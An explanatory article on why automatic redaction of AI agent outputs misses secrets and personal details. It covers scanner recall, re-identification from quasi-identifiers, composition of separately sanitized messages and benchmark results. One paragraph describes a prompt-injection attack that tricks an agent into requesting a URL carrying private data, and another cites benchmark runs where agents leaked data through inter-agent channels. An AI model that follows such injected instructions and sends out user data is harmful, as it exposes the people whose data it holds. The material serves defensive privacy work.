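# How automatic sanitization of AI agent outputs fails and creates false assurance

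## What output sanitizers do and where they sit

An output sanitizer is software that automatically finds sensitive strings in the text an AI agent emits or stores, and removes or replaces them. An agent here is an AI model that uses tools to act over many steps, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages. As it works, it handles passwords, names, account numbers and private links, and it copies many of them into what it writes. Companies therefore run that text through a sanitizer before anyone else reads it.

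Most of the technology in output sanitizers is older than agents. Developers built secret scanners to keep credentials out of published code. These credentials, or secrets, include passwords, access tokens and API keys (strings that let one program use another's service). Other teams built detectors for personal data in medical files and customer records. Agent products now combine the two and apply them to much messier text.

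### What an agent emits

An agent writes more than its reply to the user. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), a study of leaks among cooperating agents, lists seven channels: the final reply, messages to other agents, tool arguments, tool results, shared memory, visible reasoning and logs, and artifacts such as finished files. Much of this also ends up in the agent trace, the stored record of a session. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, defines trace fields for chat history, model output, tool arguments and tool results, and warns that all four may hold sensitive information. Hugging Face's *Agent Traces*, a guide to publishing such records, adds local file paths, private code and screenshots. Because text in a screenshot is stored as pixels, the open-source toolkit described in Microsoft's *Presidio* first runs character recognition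 on the image and then searches the recovered text.

Agents handle this material because the work requires it. An agent that deploys code needs a key, and one that schedules staff needs their names. Databricks' *Redact PII from traces before export* ("PII" is personally identifiable information) includes a demonstration agent whose only tool is designed to return a customer's bank account number. Agents also get secrets by accident, as when one opens a configuration file to check a setting and gets the database password too. Secrets spread further when agents work together, because they tend to pass each other the full context of a task, according to *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for groups of agents.

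### One message, before and after

Suppose a scheduling agent at an invented hospital, Tarnwick General, posts this in a channel that the hospital shares with an outside software contractor:

> The on-call export for Dr Miriam Okafor works again. The old key had expired, so I swapped in 7Qm2xT9bLr4Zp8Wd and redeployed from commit 9f3c2ab71ed8. Her leave request is at files.tarnwick.example/s/okafor-leave. As Tarnwick General's only children's heart surgeon she needs cover every third Tuesday and the two days after it until June, and she can't work on the infectious diseases ward in that time.

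A sanitizer that targets names, credentials and private links would, if it made no mistakes, turn it into this:

> The on-call export for Dr [NAME] works again. The old key had expired, so I swapped in [API KEY] and redeployed from commit 9f3c2ab71ed8. Her leave request is at [PRIVATE LINK]. As Tarnwick General's only children's heart surgeon, she needs cover every third Tuesday and the two days after it until June, and she can't work on the infectious diseases ward during that time.

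The bracketed labels are placeholders. The contractor can no longer use the key or open the leave request, which is a real gain. But a reader of the second version can still learn a good deal:

- Who the doctor is. The hospital has one children's heart surgeon, and its staff page probably names her.
- That she may be having chemotherapy. Absences at three-week intervals, with days to recover and no contact with infections, fit that treatment, though the agent never mentioned an illness.
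- When the hospital will be without its only specialist.
- That somebody has just installed a working key, and which version of the code uses it.

The full name is a direct identifier, a detail that identifies one person by itself. The job, the hospital and the pronoun "she" are quasi-identifiers, details that don't identify anyone alone but may do so together. Here they reduce the anonymity set, the group of people who match everything still in the text, to one person. Working out the illness is attribute inference, and linking it back to the doctor's name is re-identification.

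Recall and precision measure how well a detector performs. Suppose a worse sanitizer masked the name, the key and the harmless commit code, but missed the link. It found two of the three sensitive items, so its recall is two-thirds. The missed link is a false negative, so the false-negative rate is one-third. Two of the three items it masked were sensitive, so its precision is also two-thirds. The miss is worse than these figures show, because the link contains "okafor" and so reveals the name that the sanitizer masked.

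The sanitizer in the example, by contrast, scored perfectly on both measures, yet a reader can still guess the diagnosis from its output. This can happen because recall counts only the items that someone labeled sensitive. If the job, the hospital and the leave pattern were also labeled sensitive, recall for the same output would drop from three out of three to three out of six.

### From pattern to placeholder

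Sanitizers usually chain several methods, starting with the one that needs the least computation. Pattern matching compares text with known formats, such as the few four-letter prefixes that Amazon access keys start with. Grafana's *PII and secrets redaction*, documentation for a product that records agent sessions, describes software that takes its patterns from Gitleaks, a widely used open-source secret scanner. Grafana adds looser rules that flag whatever follows "PASSWORD=" or "TOKEN=", but applies them only to tool arguments, tool results and system prompts, to avoid false alarms in the model's prose. The Tarnwick key has no vendor prefix and sits in an ordinary sentence, so it would probably get past both sets of rules. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret scanning, similarly separates specific detectors, one per type of credential, from generic ones that catch the rest with slightly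 lower precision.

Generic detection often relies on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a string's characters are. Entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the different characters, where *p* is each character's share of the string. The string "aaaaaa111111" scores 1 bit per character. The Tarnwick key, with sixteen characters and no repeats, scores 4. *Rare Not Random*, an essay by the maintainer of Gitleaks's successor Betterleaks, gives the Gitleaks cutoff for generic secrets as 3.5, so the sanitizer masks the key, provided an earlier pattern has picked it out as a candidate. It would also mask the commit code, which has twelve different characters and scores 3.58, even though the code doesn't give access to anything.

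The formula also cannot give a string of *n* characters a score above log₂ *n*, so nothing shorter than twelve characters can reach 3.5, however random it is. The essay's example is the password "mcjrx4", which scores 2.58. The essay proposes instead dividing a string's length by the number of pieces a language model's tokenizer splits it into. Tokenizers keep common words whole and split up rare strings, so "Hello World" averages 3.7 characters per piece and a random access token about 1.1. This test is weak on passwords made of ordinary words.

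Neither method detects "Miriam Okafor", since names have no fixed format and are not random. To find names, sanitizers use named-entity recognition, in which a trained model marks the words that refer to people, places or organizations. Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer* describes a design in which several recognizers run over the same text, some using patterns and others trained models. Each returns a type, a start and end position, and a confidence score. Another component can use nearby words to improve detection. For example, a ten-digit number is more likely to be a phone number if it follows the word "phone".

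A language model can also rewrite the whole passage, and the result depends heavily on its instructions. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for text anonymizers, includes a prompt for replacing personal details with "XXX". One version covers only direct identifiers, and another covers indirect ones too. The method in *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) replaces each detail with a realistic fake of the same type, so John Doe becomes David Smith and dates change as well. That keeps the text fluent, but in the Tarnwick message, the hospital's only children's heart surgeon would be just as easy to find under a new surname unless the model also changed the hospital. One of the prompts in *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) addresses this more directly by asking the model to generalize a comment until nobody can infer the writer's age, location or occupation. Applied to the doctor, that might produce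 "a specialist needs regular cover this spring", which is safer but much less useful to whoever has to arrange the cover.

Links get separate treatment because some lead to harmful sites and others carry data out. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes how the Gemini assistant checks links against a list of unsafe ones and replaces any match with "suspicious link removed". OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker can trick an agent into requesting an address with private information written into it, then read that information in the server's logs. OpenAI lets its agents load an address automatically only if an independent index has already seen it on the public web. The Tarnwick link does neither of these things, but it is private because anyone who has it may be able to open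 the document behind it. There would be no reason for it to be on Google's list, and OpenAI's check applies to what an agent fetches, so the link would stay visible to everyone in the channel.

AWS's guidance, *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information*, recommends masking most types of sensitive data that a sanitizer finds, and blocking the output altogether when it contains credentials or private keys. Masks differ in how much they reveal. Grafana's placeholders name the type of secret, for example "[REDACTED:bearer-token]". DataClaw's *Export your coding agent conversations to Hugging Face as structured data*, the manual for a tool that turns coding sessions into datasets for publication, describes replacing each username with a stable hash, a code that stays the same wherever the name occurs. This is useful for research, but it also lets a reader follow one person through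 every session.

### Privacy Filter as a worked example

OpenAI released Privacy Filter in April 2026 with an unusually detailed model card on its design (OpenAI, 2026). It is a small model that anyone can download and run on a laptop. It gives every token (a word or piece of a word) one of a fixed set of labels, built from eight categories, and generates no text. The right-hand column below applies OpenAI's definitions to the Tarnwick message; it does not record a run of the model.

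| Category | What it covers | In the Tarnwick message |
|---|---|---|
| private_person | Names, usernames and handles of private people | Miriam Okafor |
| private_address | A specific location tied to a private person | Possibly the hospital |
| private_email | Personal or identifying email addresses | None |
| private_phone | A private person's phone number | None |
| private_url | Web or IP addresses that are for a private audience or identify someone | The leave-request link |
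| private_date | Birth dates and other dates that identify a private person | Possibly "until June" |
| account_number | Card, bank and other account numbers | None |
| secret | API keys, passwords and other credentials | The key |

No row covers a job, a pattern of absences or a restriction on ward duty. This is partly deliberate, because OpenAI trained the model to prioritize personal identifiers and often to keep context that is not strongly linked to a person.

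Each of the eight categories has four labels, for a token that begins a sensitive span, continues it, ends it, or makes up the whole span. A background label for all other tokens brings the total to 33. The model scores every token for each label, using the words on both sides within a window of 257 tokens.

Taking the top label for each token separately would produce ragged results. Suppose the software splits "Okafor" into "Oka" and "for". The second piece looks like a common preposition, so the model might score it as background and leave half a surname in the text. Privacy Filter instead uses the Viterbi algorithm, a standard way of finding the best path through a sequence. It compares complete labelings of the passage, each with a total of roughly this form:

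score = start term + sum of token scores + sum of transition scores + end term

Each step from one label to the next has a transition score, and the decoder rules out impossible label sequences, such as a span that begins and never ends. It must therefore either end the name after "Oka" or extend it to include "for", and it picks the option with the higher total score for the whole passage.

Users can adjust six of the transition settings. Making the model more likely to open and continue spans produces broader masks and higher recall, but it also masks more commit codes. Adjusting the settings the other way protects precision. The right setting depends on the use, since a hospital releasing records and an engineer reading error logs stand to lose different things. The settings change how readily the model marks a birth date or a key, but they cannot add a category. To add one, the user has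 to retrain the model on new examples.

Even the eight existing categories have unclear boundaries. In the sample email that OpenAI published with the release, the filter masks a product launch date as a private date, though a launch date hardly identifies a private person. Readers of the masked email can still see that a launch is coming and that it is part of the second-quarter rollout.

### Where the scan happens, and how it fails

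A sanitizer protects only the text that passes through it. Grafana's software cleans session data before sending it to storage, and a separate layer can clean requests before they reach the model. The Databricks method changes only the recorded trace, so the model and its tools still exchange the original values. A company could install it, find no key in the trace of the Tarnwick session, and still have the working key in the contractor's channel.

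A "clean" result can hide several kinds of problem, and each requires different evidence to find. The simplest is a missed item, where the scanner read the text but failed to recognize a key, name or link. Researchers can measure these misses with labeled test sets. OpenAI reports 98% recall for Privacy Filter on one synthetic benchmark. Better detectors reduce the number of missed items.

Improving a detector does not protect output paths that it never scans. AWS warns against filtering replies to users while leaving agent-to-agent messages and memory unfiltered. In 2,076 of the 4,979 runs recorded in *AgentLeak* (41.7%), the final reply passed every privacy test while sensitive data appeared in messages between agents or in shared memory. This is good evidence that a clean reply is a poor indicator of whether the rest of a session is clean. It is weaker evidence of how often real deployments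 harm someone, because these were benchmark runs and the figure counts sensitive data that entered an internal channel, whether or not an outsider read it.

Inference is the hardest of these failures to see because it can happen even when the sanitizer works as specified. The surgeon's name has been removed from the Tarnwick message, every path is covered, and recall is perfect, but a colleague can still tell who is ill. Testing for this requires an adversary, human or machine, who tries to infer the missing facts from the remaining text.

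Sanitizers create false assurance when people trust sanitized output more than the sanitizer's performance justifies and share it more freely as a result. Measuring recall can't establish that this happens, because it also depends on how people behave. A leaky scanner may cause no false assurance if its users distrust it, while an excellent one may cause plenty if a manager forwards a masked message, unread, to a contractor they would never have shown the original. OpenAI's model card warns against over-reliance, but that warning doesn't show how users behave. To test for false assurance, researchers would have to compare what people share when they believe a text has been sanitized with what they share when they don't.

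## Theory: why removing identifiers does not remove what they reveal

Disclosure control is the study of how to publish data about people without exposing any one of them. It grew out of work on census tables and medical records, and it explains why the Tarnwick message still identified one surgeon after a sanitizer had removed her name.

### How few details it takes

In the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency that buys health insurance for state employees removed the names from the records of about 135,000 employees and family members, then gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, paid twenty dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, where the state's governor, William Weld, lived. *k-Anonymity* (2002) reports that six voters on the list shared Weld's birth date, three of those six were men, and Weld was the only one of the three in his ZIP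 code. The medical data included birth date, sex and ZIP code, so anyone with the voter list could find his records.

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from 1990 census figures that ZIP code, sex and full birth date probably single out 87% of Americans. The estimate fell to 53% when the ZIP code was replaced with the town, and to 18% when it was replaced with the county.

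The 87% is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not explain the gap, but Sweeney's counting rule probably accounts for much of it. The rule compares the number of people in an age band with the number of birth dates and sexes they could have. Ages 25 to 34 allow 2 × 365 × 10 = 7,300 combinations, so if a ZIP code has 4,000 residents of that age, the rule counts all 4,000 as likely to be unique. In reality many of them would share a combination by chance. Golle allows for this by assuming that births fall evenly across the year. If *n* people share a ZIP code, sex and birth year, the expected share whose birthday nobody else in the group has is:

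(364/365)ⁿ⁻¹

If the 4,000 residents are spread evenly over ten birth years and two sexes, they form groups of 200, and the formula gives 58%. Mathematician and blogger John D. Cook gets about 64% from a rougher calculation that uses 25,000 people for the average ZIP code and 56,940 combinations of birth date and sex.

Even when a person's details are unique, a reader needs a second source to connect them to a name. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) describes a test on volunteers who had put their DNA data online. About 579 of them had given all three details, and Sweeney named 241 (42%) using voter rolls and other public records. For the Tarnwick surgeon, the second source would be the hospital's staff page.

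### Hiding people in groups

Sweeney's remedy was k-anonymity, which requires every combination of quasi-identifiers in a table to appear in at least *k* rows. Publishers usually achieve this by making details coarser, such as cutting a birth date to a year or the ZIP code 02138 to 0213*. If *k* is five, someone who matches the table against a voter list on those details finds at least five candidate rows for each person in the table.

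*k*-anonymity protects people's identities, but it can still expose information they wanted to hide. In Sweeney's own sample table, where *k* = 2, one group consists of two Black women born in 1965, and both have hypertension. Anyone who knows that such a woman is in the table learns her diagnosis without working out which row is hers. *ℓ-Diversity*, by Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, describes the same problem in a group of four. A woman knows that her 31-year-old neighbor is in a hospital's 4-anonymous table, finds the four rows that could be his, and sees that all four patients have cancer.

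They also estimate how often this would happen. Suppose 60,000 records are split into groups of five, and three conditions are equally common. The chance that all five people in a group have the same condition is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81. This would happen in about 148 of the 12,000 groups, exposing about 740 people.

ℓ-diversity requires variety within each group. In one version, *p* is the share of the group with each sensitive value, and every group must satisfy:

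−Σ *p* log *p* ≥ log ℓ

A group in which everyone has cancer scores 0, which is log 1. A group split evenly between two conditions scores log 2, so it is 2-diverse. The rule also hinders but does not stop readers with background knowledge, since they have to rule out more alternatives.

Agents can create uniform groups too. If the Tarnwick agent wrote that all four members of last night's heart team had tested positive for tuberculosis, a sanitizer could remove every name and still leave all four exposed.

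A single message raises a further difficulty, because there are no other rows it could be confused with. Its anonymity set, the group of people it could be about, lies outside the text. Sweeney considered a rule of this kind, called k-map, which requires each released record to match at least *k* people in the outside world. She judged it extremely difficult for a publisher to check, since the publisher rarely knows what other data exist.

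### Shrinking the anonymity set

Suppose Tarnwick has 400,000 residents, including everyone who works at its hospital. The table below applies the clues left in the sanitized message one at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Clue | Share of the city | People left if the clues were independent | People actually left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | All | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| "She" | 1 in 2 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
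| Works at Tarnwick General | 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Is a doctor | 1 in 250 | 8 | 250 |
| Is a surgeon | 1 in 2,000 | 0.004 | 12 |
| Is the only children's heart surgeon | 1 in 400,000 | 0.00000001 | 1 |

The third column multiplies the shares together. That is valid only if the clues are independent, meaning that one clue does not make another more or less likely. Here they are closely related. Three-quarters of the hospital's staff are women, doctors are far more common in a hospital than in the rest of the city, and every surgeon is a doctor. Once the reader knows that the subject is a doctor, multiplication leaves 8 possible people, but the true number is 250, so the method overstates the risk.

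Correlation can also make the risk worse than it looks. Only 12 of the hospital's 60 surgeons are women, so an estimate of 30, based on half the city being female, would understate how easily each woman could be identified. Sweeney found a similar case in Chicago's ZIP code 60602, which consisted mainly of a retirement community and had fewer than twelve residents under 65. A man born in 1954 would have stood out there in 1990, although his birth year was common in the country as a whole. *RAT-Bench* gives the example of chief executives, among whom a 30-year-old woman is easier to identify than a 50-year-old man.

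Estimates that count clues in bits, where each bit halves the set of possible people, rest on the same assumption. John D. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* adds up ZIP code, sex and birth date to 29.7 bits, slightly more than the 28 to 29 needed to pick out one American. Cook points out that the sum treats sex and age as unrelated, even though women live longer. Counting how many people have the whole combination is safer.

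The table leaves out the surgeon's absences because no public list records who is away every third Tuesday. But a colleague who has noticed an empty office on those days might identify the surgeon from the absences alone. The anonymity set therefore depends on who reads the output, and the sanitizer usually has no information about who that will be.

### When safe releases combine

A reader who has more than one sanitized release can combine them to learn what they were meant to hide. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which two hospitals in one city each publish a k-anonymous table. Alice, who is 28, has recently visited both hospitals, and her employer knows this. Alice matches four records in one table and six in the other. AIDS is the only condition that appears in both sets of records,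 so the employer learns her diagnosis even though each table is k-anonymous on its own.

To see how often this works, they drew pairs of overlapping samples from two census datasets, anonymized each sample separately with *k* = 5, and treated occupation as the secret. Comparing the two releases revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the people in both samples for one dataset and about 60% for the other. Larger groups reduced the risk, but adding ℓ-diversity still left a considerable one, because two varied lists may have only one value in common. These figures assume the attacker can find each person's group in both tables, which is easy with some anonymization methods and harder with others.

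An agent that sends many separately sanitized messages is much like the two hospitals. Suppose that on Monday the Tarnwick agent writes that [PERSON_4], a woman surgeon, needs cover, and 12 people fit that description. On Wednesday it writes that [PERSON_4] works in the children's unit, which has 40 staff. Each message on its own would pass a rule requiring at least five people to fit. But the children's unit has only one woman surgeon, so the two messages together identify her.

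The numbered placeholder makes this easy because it shows that both messages are about the same person. A plain [NAME] would have left some doubt, although the timing or subject of the messages might have settled it. Sweeney described the equivalent problem for tables and called it a complementary release attack. In her example, two versions of the same medical table are each 2-anonymous, but both include the patients' medical problems, and joining them on that column produces unique rows. DataClaw's stable username hashes can link coding sessions in the same way.

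Sweeney proposed building each later release on the earlier ones, or treating every column already released as a quasi-identifier. A sanitizer that checks each message without keeping a record of earlier ones can do neither. It would need to track everything the agent had already disclosed and to whom. If several agents handle the same person's data, they would all have to share that record.

Recent work on agents has begun to treat this as a separate problem. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of agent privacy, distinguishes between inference, which uses a single response, and composition, which combines several. It describes composition as the outcome that step-by-step controls address least. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies a hostile agent that questions several other agents. Each gives a truthful but partial answer that it judges harmless.

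*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures leakage in a chain of agents as mutual information, the amount that an output reveals about a secret. It shows mathematically that limiting each agent's leakage does not hold the whole chain to the same limit. Checking each message separately can miss a leak. For example, if one agent writes that the surgeon's leave starts three days after the board meeting, and another writes that the board meets on May 4, neither message alone reveals when her leave starts, but the two together do.

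### Any detail can identify someone

k-anonymity requires the publisher to know in advance which details a reader could look up elsewhere. Sweeney stated this as an assumption and conceded that people become easier to identify if the publisher gets it wrong. For many kinds of data, nobody can draw up such a list.

In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) tested how much someone would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two were wrong and their dates were off by up to 14 days. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough.

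Their method works because the data are sparse. Each subscriber has rated a tiny fraction of the available films, and the vast majority of subscribers have records unlike any other in the dataset. The algorithm scores every record by how well it fits the known ratings and gives rare films more weight, so a film that 100 people have rated counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000 ratings. It accepts the best match only if its score is clearly ahead of the second best, which lets it tolerate errors and detect when the person is missing from the data. The number of known facts sufficient to find someone grows only with the logarithm of the number of records, so a much bigger dataset gives little extra protection.

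The 99% figure measures how distinctive the records are to someone who already knows those ratings, not how many subscribers a stranger could name. Narayanan and Shmatikov did match some Netflix records to known users of the Internet Movie Database, a public film site, and uncovered their apparent political preferences.

Agent traces are probably sparse in the same way. A long coding session may show an unusual project name, a rare error message, a particular set of tools and a habit of working at three in the morning. Standard lists of identifiers include none of these, but a colleague might recognize any of them.

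Outside information also accumulates. Narayanan and Shmatikov describe a subscriber, Alice, whose film history someone has linked to her name. If she later opens an account under a new identity and discusses the same films, the old link exposes the new account too. The legal scholar Paul Ohm made this "accretion problem" a central argument of *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010), explaining that each successful link adds to the outside information people can use to make the next one. A sanitized trace may therefore be safe when a company publishes it but identify someone a year later.

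### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy avoids the need to guess what readers know. It places a condition on the procedure that produces an output, and the output has to involve some randomness. A procedure *A* is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ in one person's data, and for any set of outputs *S*:

Pr[*A*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*]

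A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. Ganta and colleagues explain that, whatever else readers know, they draw nearly the same conclusions about a person whether or not that person's data were included. A guarantee also holds across repeated releases, but the values of ε can at worst add up, so two releases at 0.1 together satisfy the condition at 0.2.

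This works well for statistics. Suppose Tarnwick General publishes how many of its 4,000 staff are on medical leave. One person changes the total by at most one, so random noise of a few units hides whether the surgeon is included. A manager can plan as well with 143 as with the true figure of 140.

Differential privacy suits the agent's message badly, because the message is meant to convey a fact about one person. Suppose the agent must satisfy the condition at ε = 1, and when the surgeon needs cover it sends "the surgeon needs cover" 90% of the time and stays silent 10% of the time. Silence can then be at most e (about 2.72) times as likely when her data show no need for cover, or 27%. The agent would therefore have to send the same request at least 73% of the time when she doesn't need cover, and nobody could plan a schedule around that. A smaller ε would make the two cases even harder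 to tell apart.

Researchers have adapted differential privacy to text, for example by randomly replacing words or by generating new documents from a large collection. Replacing words often makes the text harder to read and less truthful, and generating new documents requires many existing ones, so neither method suits a single message that has to stay accurate.

### Whether anyone can specify what is private

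A sanitizer needs patterns, labels or instructions that specify what to remove. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that no adequate specification exists for free text. They discuss the data that companies use to train language models, but their argument is about text in general, and most of it applies to what agents write.

A sanitizer can easily find a social security number written as nine digits, but it has much more trouble when the number is spelled out in words. Private information can also be spread across several messages. If Alice tells Bob about her divorce, a sanitizer might delete her message but leave Bob's question about who will have custody of the children, which reveals the same thing. Whether information is private also depends on context. A phone number may be private if it belongs to a person but public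 if it belongs to a company. What counts as private can also change over time. Journalists kept the Panama Papers, a huge leak of financial documents, secret for a year before publishing them.

Brown and colleagues conclude that sanitizing free text either protects privacy too little or removes nearly everything, unless the private information is well defined and private in every context. That exception covers the API key in the Tarnwick message but not the surgeon's pattern of absences.

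They raise a related objection to differential privacy. The guarantee covers one "record," and someone has to decide what counts as a record. If a record is everything one user wrote, the guarantee protects Alice only as much as leaving out her own messages would, and Bob may have told others about the divorce. In the Tarnwick case, the surgeon did not write the message, so leaving out the surgeon's own messages would not have removed it.

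Brown and colleagues' 2022 claim that algorithms cannot judge context is less true now, because language models have become much better at it. But even a better model cannot use context that is missing from the text. The Tarnwick message does not show whether the surgeon has told her colleagues that she is ill, so even a careful human editor could not tell from the message alone whether her absences were a secret.

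The main reply is that risk can be lowered without a perfect definition of privacy. Golle's figures support this. ZIP code, sex and full birth date single out 63% of Americans, but the share falls to 4.2% if only the month and year of birth are given, and to 0.2% if only the year is. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* accordingly argues that Sweeney's work is important but should not be taken to discredit de-identification in general. In the Tarnwick message, changing "only children's heart surgeon" to "surgeon" would raise the anonymity set from 1 to 12, and also removing "she" would raise it to 60, though the message would be less useful for arranging the cover.

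*Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to automate the search for such a compromise. A language model generates several broader but still true replacements for a sensitive phrase. The system then prompts the model to infer the original from each replacement and the surrounding text, and keeps the most informative replacement for which the inference fails. On a text anonymization benchmark, this raised the risk of re-identification by less than one percentage point compared with deleting the phrases. A sanitizer can therefore preserve more meaning than deletion does at little extra risk, but the result doesn't establish that the remaining risk is low. The method also relies on another tool to find the sensitive phrases first.

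The two positions overlap. *RAT-Bench* cites Brown and colleagues' objection as a reason to stop relying on recall, and instead estimates how many people in the US share the details an attacker can recover. Brown and colleagues give good reason to doubt any claim that a sanitizer has removed everything private from free text. Golle's figures and the work on replacements show that people can measure and reduce the risk for particular details in a particular population. Such an estimate depends on which reader the tester had in mind. "A surgeon needs cover every third Tuesday" may hide one person among 60 from a stranger with a staff list, but it offers little protection from a colleague who has noticed the empty office.

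## Laboratory tests of secret scanners and personal-data detectors

Recall is the natural measure for secrets because anyone who copies an API key that a sanitizer misses can use it, but it is a poor guide to whether readers can re-identify a person. Researchers have measured recall on source code, web pages and invented customer records. Agent traces mix this kind of material with conversation and terminal output, so the results give only a rough idea of how well a sanitizer would work on them.

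### The 2023 baseline

In *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023) ran nine scanners over 818 public code repositories with 15,084 known secrets. Developers often copy a secret into several files, so the team calculated recall in two ways. One counted every copy and required the scanner to report its exact location. The other counted each distinct secret once and accepted a report of it anywhere in the repository.

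| Scanner | Precision | Recall, every copy | Recall, distinct secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | 46% | 86% | 88% |
| SpectralOps | 0.3% | Not measured | 67% |
| TruffleHog | 6% | 31% | 52% |
| "Commercial X" (maker withheld its name) | 25% | 22% | 48% |
| ggshield | 19% | 23% | 46% |
| Whispers | 1% | 1% | 38% |
| GitHub's scanner | 75% | 3% | 36% |
| git-secrets | 5% | 4% | 21% |
| Repo-supervisor | 2% | Not measured | 17% |

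No scanner had both high precision and high recall. GitHub's scanner raised only 1,721 alerts, three-quarters of them correct, but it found just 36% of the distinct secrets and 3% of the copies. (The paper's text gives this scanner's recall as 6%, which matches neither figure in the paper's table.) SpectralOps found two-thirds of the distinct secrets but raised 1.5 million alerts, of which about one in 320 was correct.

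A sanitizer has to mask every copy of a secret, whereas a developer who plans to cancel a leaked key needs only one alert, so the lower recall figures are more relevant to agents. Those figures may be somewhat too low, because when a scanner lists a repeated secret only once, the other copies count as missed even if it scanned them all.

The team then examined 50 misses from each scanner. Some came from faulty patterns. Whispers, for example, only matched text that ended in "key" or "token", so it could miss a line that begins with "api_key=". Other misses came from skipped files. To avoid false alarms, GitGuardian's ggshield ignored HTML files, which held 1,337 of the known secrets, about 9%. The rest came from missing rules. TruffleHog had no detector for IGDB or Mashape keys, and Whispers' rules were last updated in August 2021.

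For these reasons, scanners miss some types of secrets much more often than others. Gitleaks found 99% of the distinct private keys but only 41% of the database and server addresses that contained credentials. TruffleHog found 98% of those addresses but only 17% of the passwords.

Since the 2023 ranking, GitHub has added detection of unstructured secrets such as database passwords, and Gitleaks has a successor, Betterleaks. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to choosing a product now, but missing rules were still a major cause of misses in tests published in 2026.

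### An incomplete answer key

The known secrets came from a dataset called SecretBench. To build it, Basak, Neil and colleagues (2023) searched GitHub with 761 patterns, 751 of them from TruffleHog's source code. They chose 818 repositories that together matched as many patterns as possible, ran TruffleHog and Gitleaks on them, and labeled the 97,479 strings the tools flagged. The labels look sound, because two people judged every string separately and mostly agreed. Only six of the 56 developers who answered a survey about their own code disputed the label.

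If TruffleHog and Gitleaks both missed a password, it never entered the dataset, so the miss didn't lower either scanner's measured recall. Suppose the dataset lists 100 secrets and Gitleaks finds 88 of them, a measured recall of 88%. If the repositories contain 20 more secrets that neither scanner detected, its real recall is 88 out of 120, or 73%.

The error can only make recall too high for the two scanners that supplied the candidates, but it could make recall too high or too low for the other seven. When a scanner found a real secret that was missing from the answer key, the finding was counted as a false alarm, which lowered the scanner's precision and added nothing to its recall.

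Basak, English and colleagues (2024), in *AssetHarvester*, describe a tool that follows values through Python programs to the commands that open a database connection, so it can recognize a password by its use even if it looks like an ordinary word. The tool found 86 secrets that were missing from SecretBench. That is few compared with the 2,114 secrets of the same kind that the dataset did contain, but the search covered only four types of database in 188 repositories and could find only secrets that its method detects.

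They also retested the nine scanners on those 2,114 database secrets. TruffleHog did best with 40% recall, Gitleaks found 2%, and GitHub's scanner, which then had no patterns for database passwords, found none. AssetHarvester found 90%, though its developers had designed it partly by studying a sample of the same data. The scores for TruffleHog and Gitleaks are puzzling because one or both must have found each secret when the dataset was compiled, yet together they could have found at most 42% in the retest. Different versions, settings or matching rules probably explain part of the drop, so the 2% is weak evidence of how Gitleaks performs in general.

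Later work uses the same labels. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) tests language models on SecretBench's labeled strings. This can show whether a model distinguishes a real key from a dummy one, but not whether it would notice a secret that no earlier scanner had flagged. Few alternatives exist. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) describes another dataset, CredData, as the only public benchmark of its kind, and access to SecretBench requires signing a data-protection agreement. *Argus* (2025), which has several language-model agents judge each suspected key, includes a test on 20 false secrets from well-known repositories. That sample is too small to provide much evidence about false alarms, and it cannot measure misses because it contains no real secrets.

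### Scanners on live web applications

Two 2026 papers tested newer scanners on the code that websites send to visitors' browsers. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026), published in September, examined about 2,000 web applications at one organization and found working credentials in 113 of them. To build the answer key, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 extracted what it judged to be secrets from the code, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked these candidates, and a human analyst added others. The key has 194 credentials. *SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026), published in November, has a key of 198 values, 40 of which are identifiers that are not secret on their own.

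| Scanner | Recall, September | Recall, November | Precision, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecretSifter | 77.8% | 79.8% | 86.3% |
| TruffleHog | 36.6% | 35.9% | 89.9% |
| SecretFinder | 32.5% | 31.8% | 4.3% |
| JSluice | 32.0% | 31.3% | 41.1% |
| Titus | 20.6% | 20.2% | 78.4% |
| JSMiner | 6.2% | 6.1% | 66.7% |
| Nuclei | 3.6% | 3.5% | 100% |
| Sensitive Discoverer | 3.6% | 3.5% | 46.7% |
| Cariddi | 1.0% | 1.0% | 100% |

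Precision in November was the same for every scanner except SecretSifter, which rose to 86.8%.

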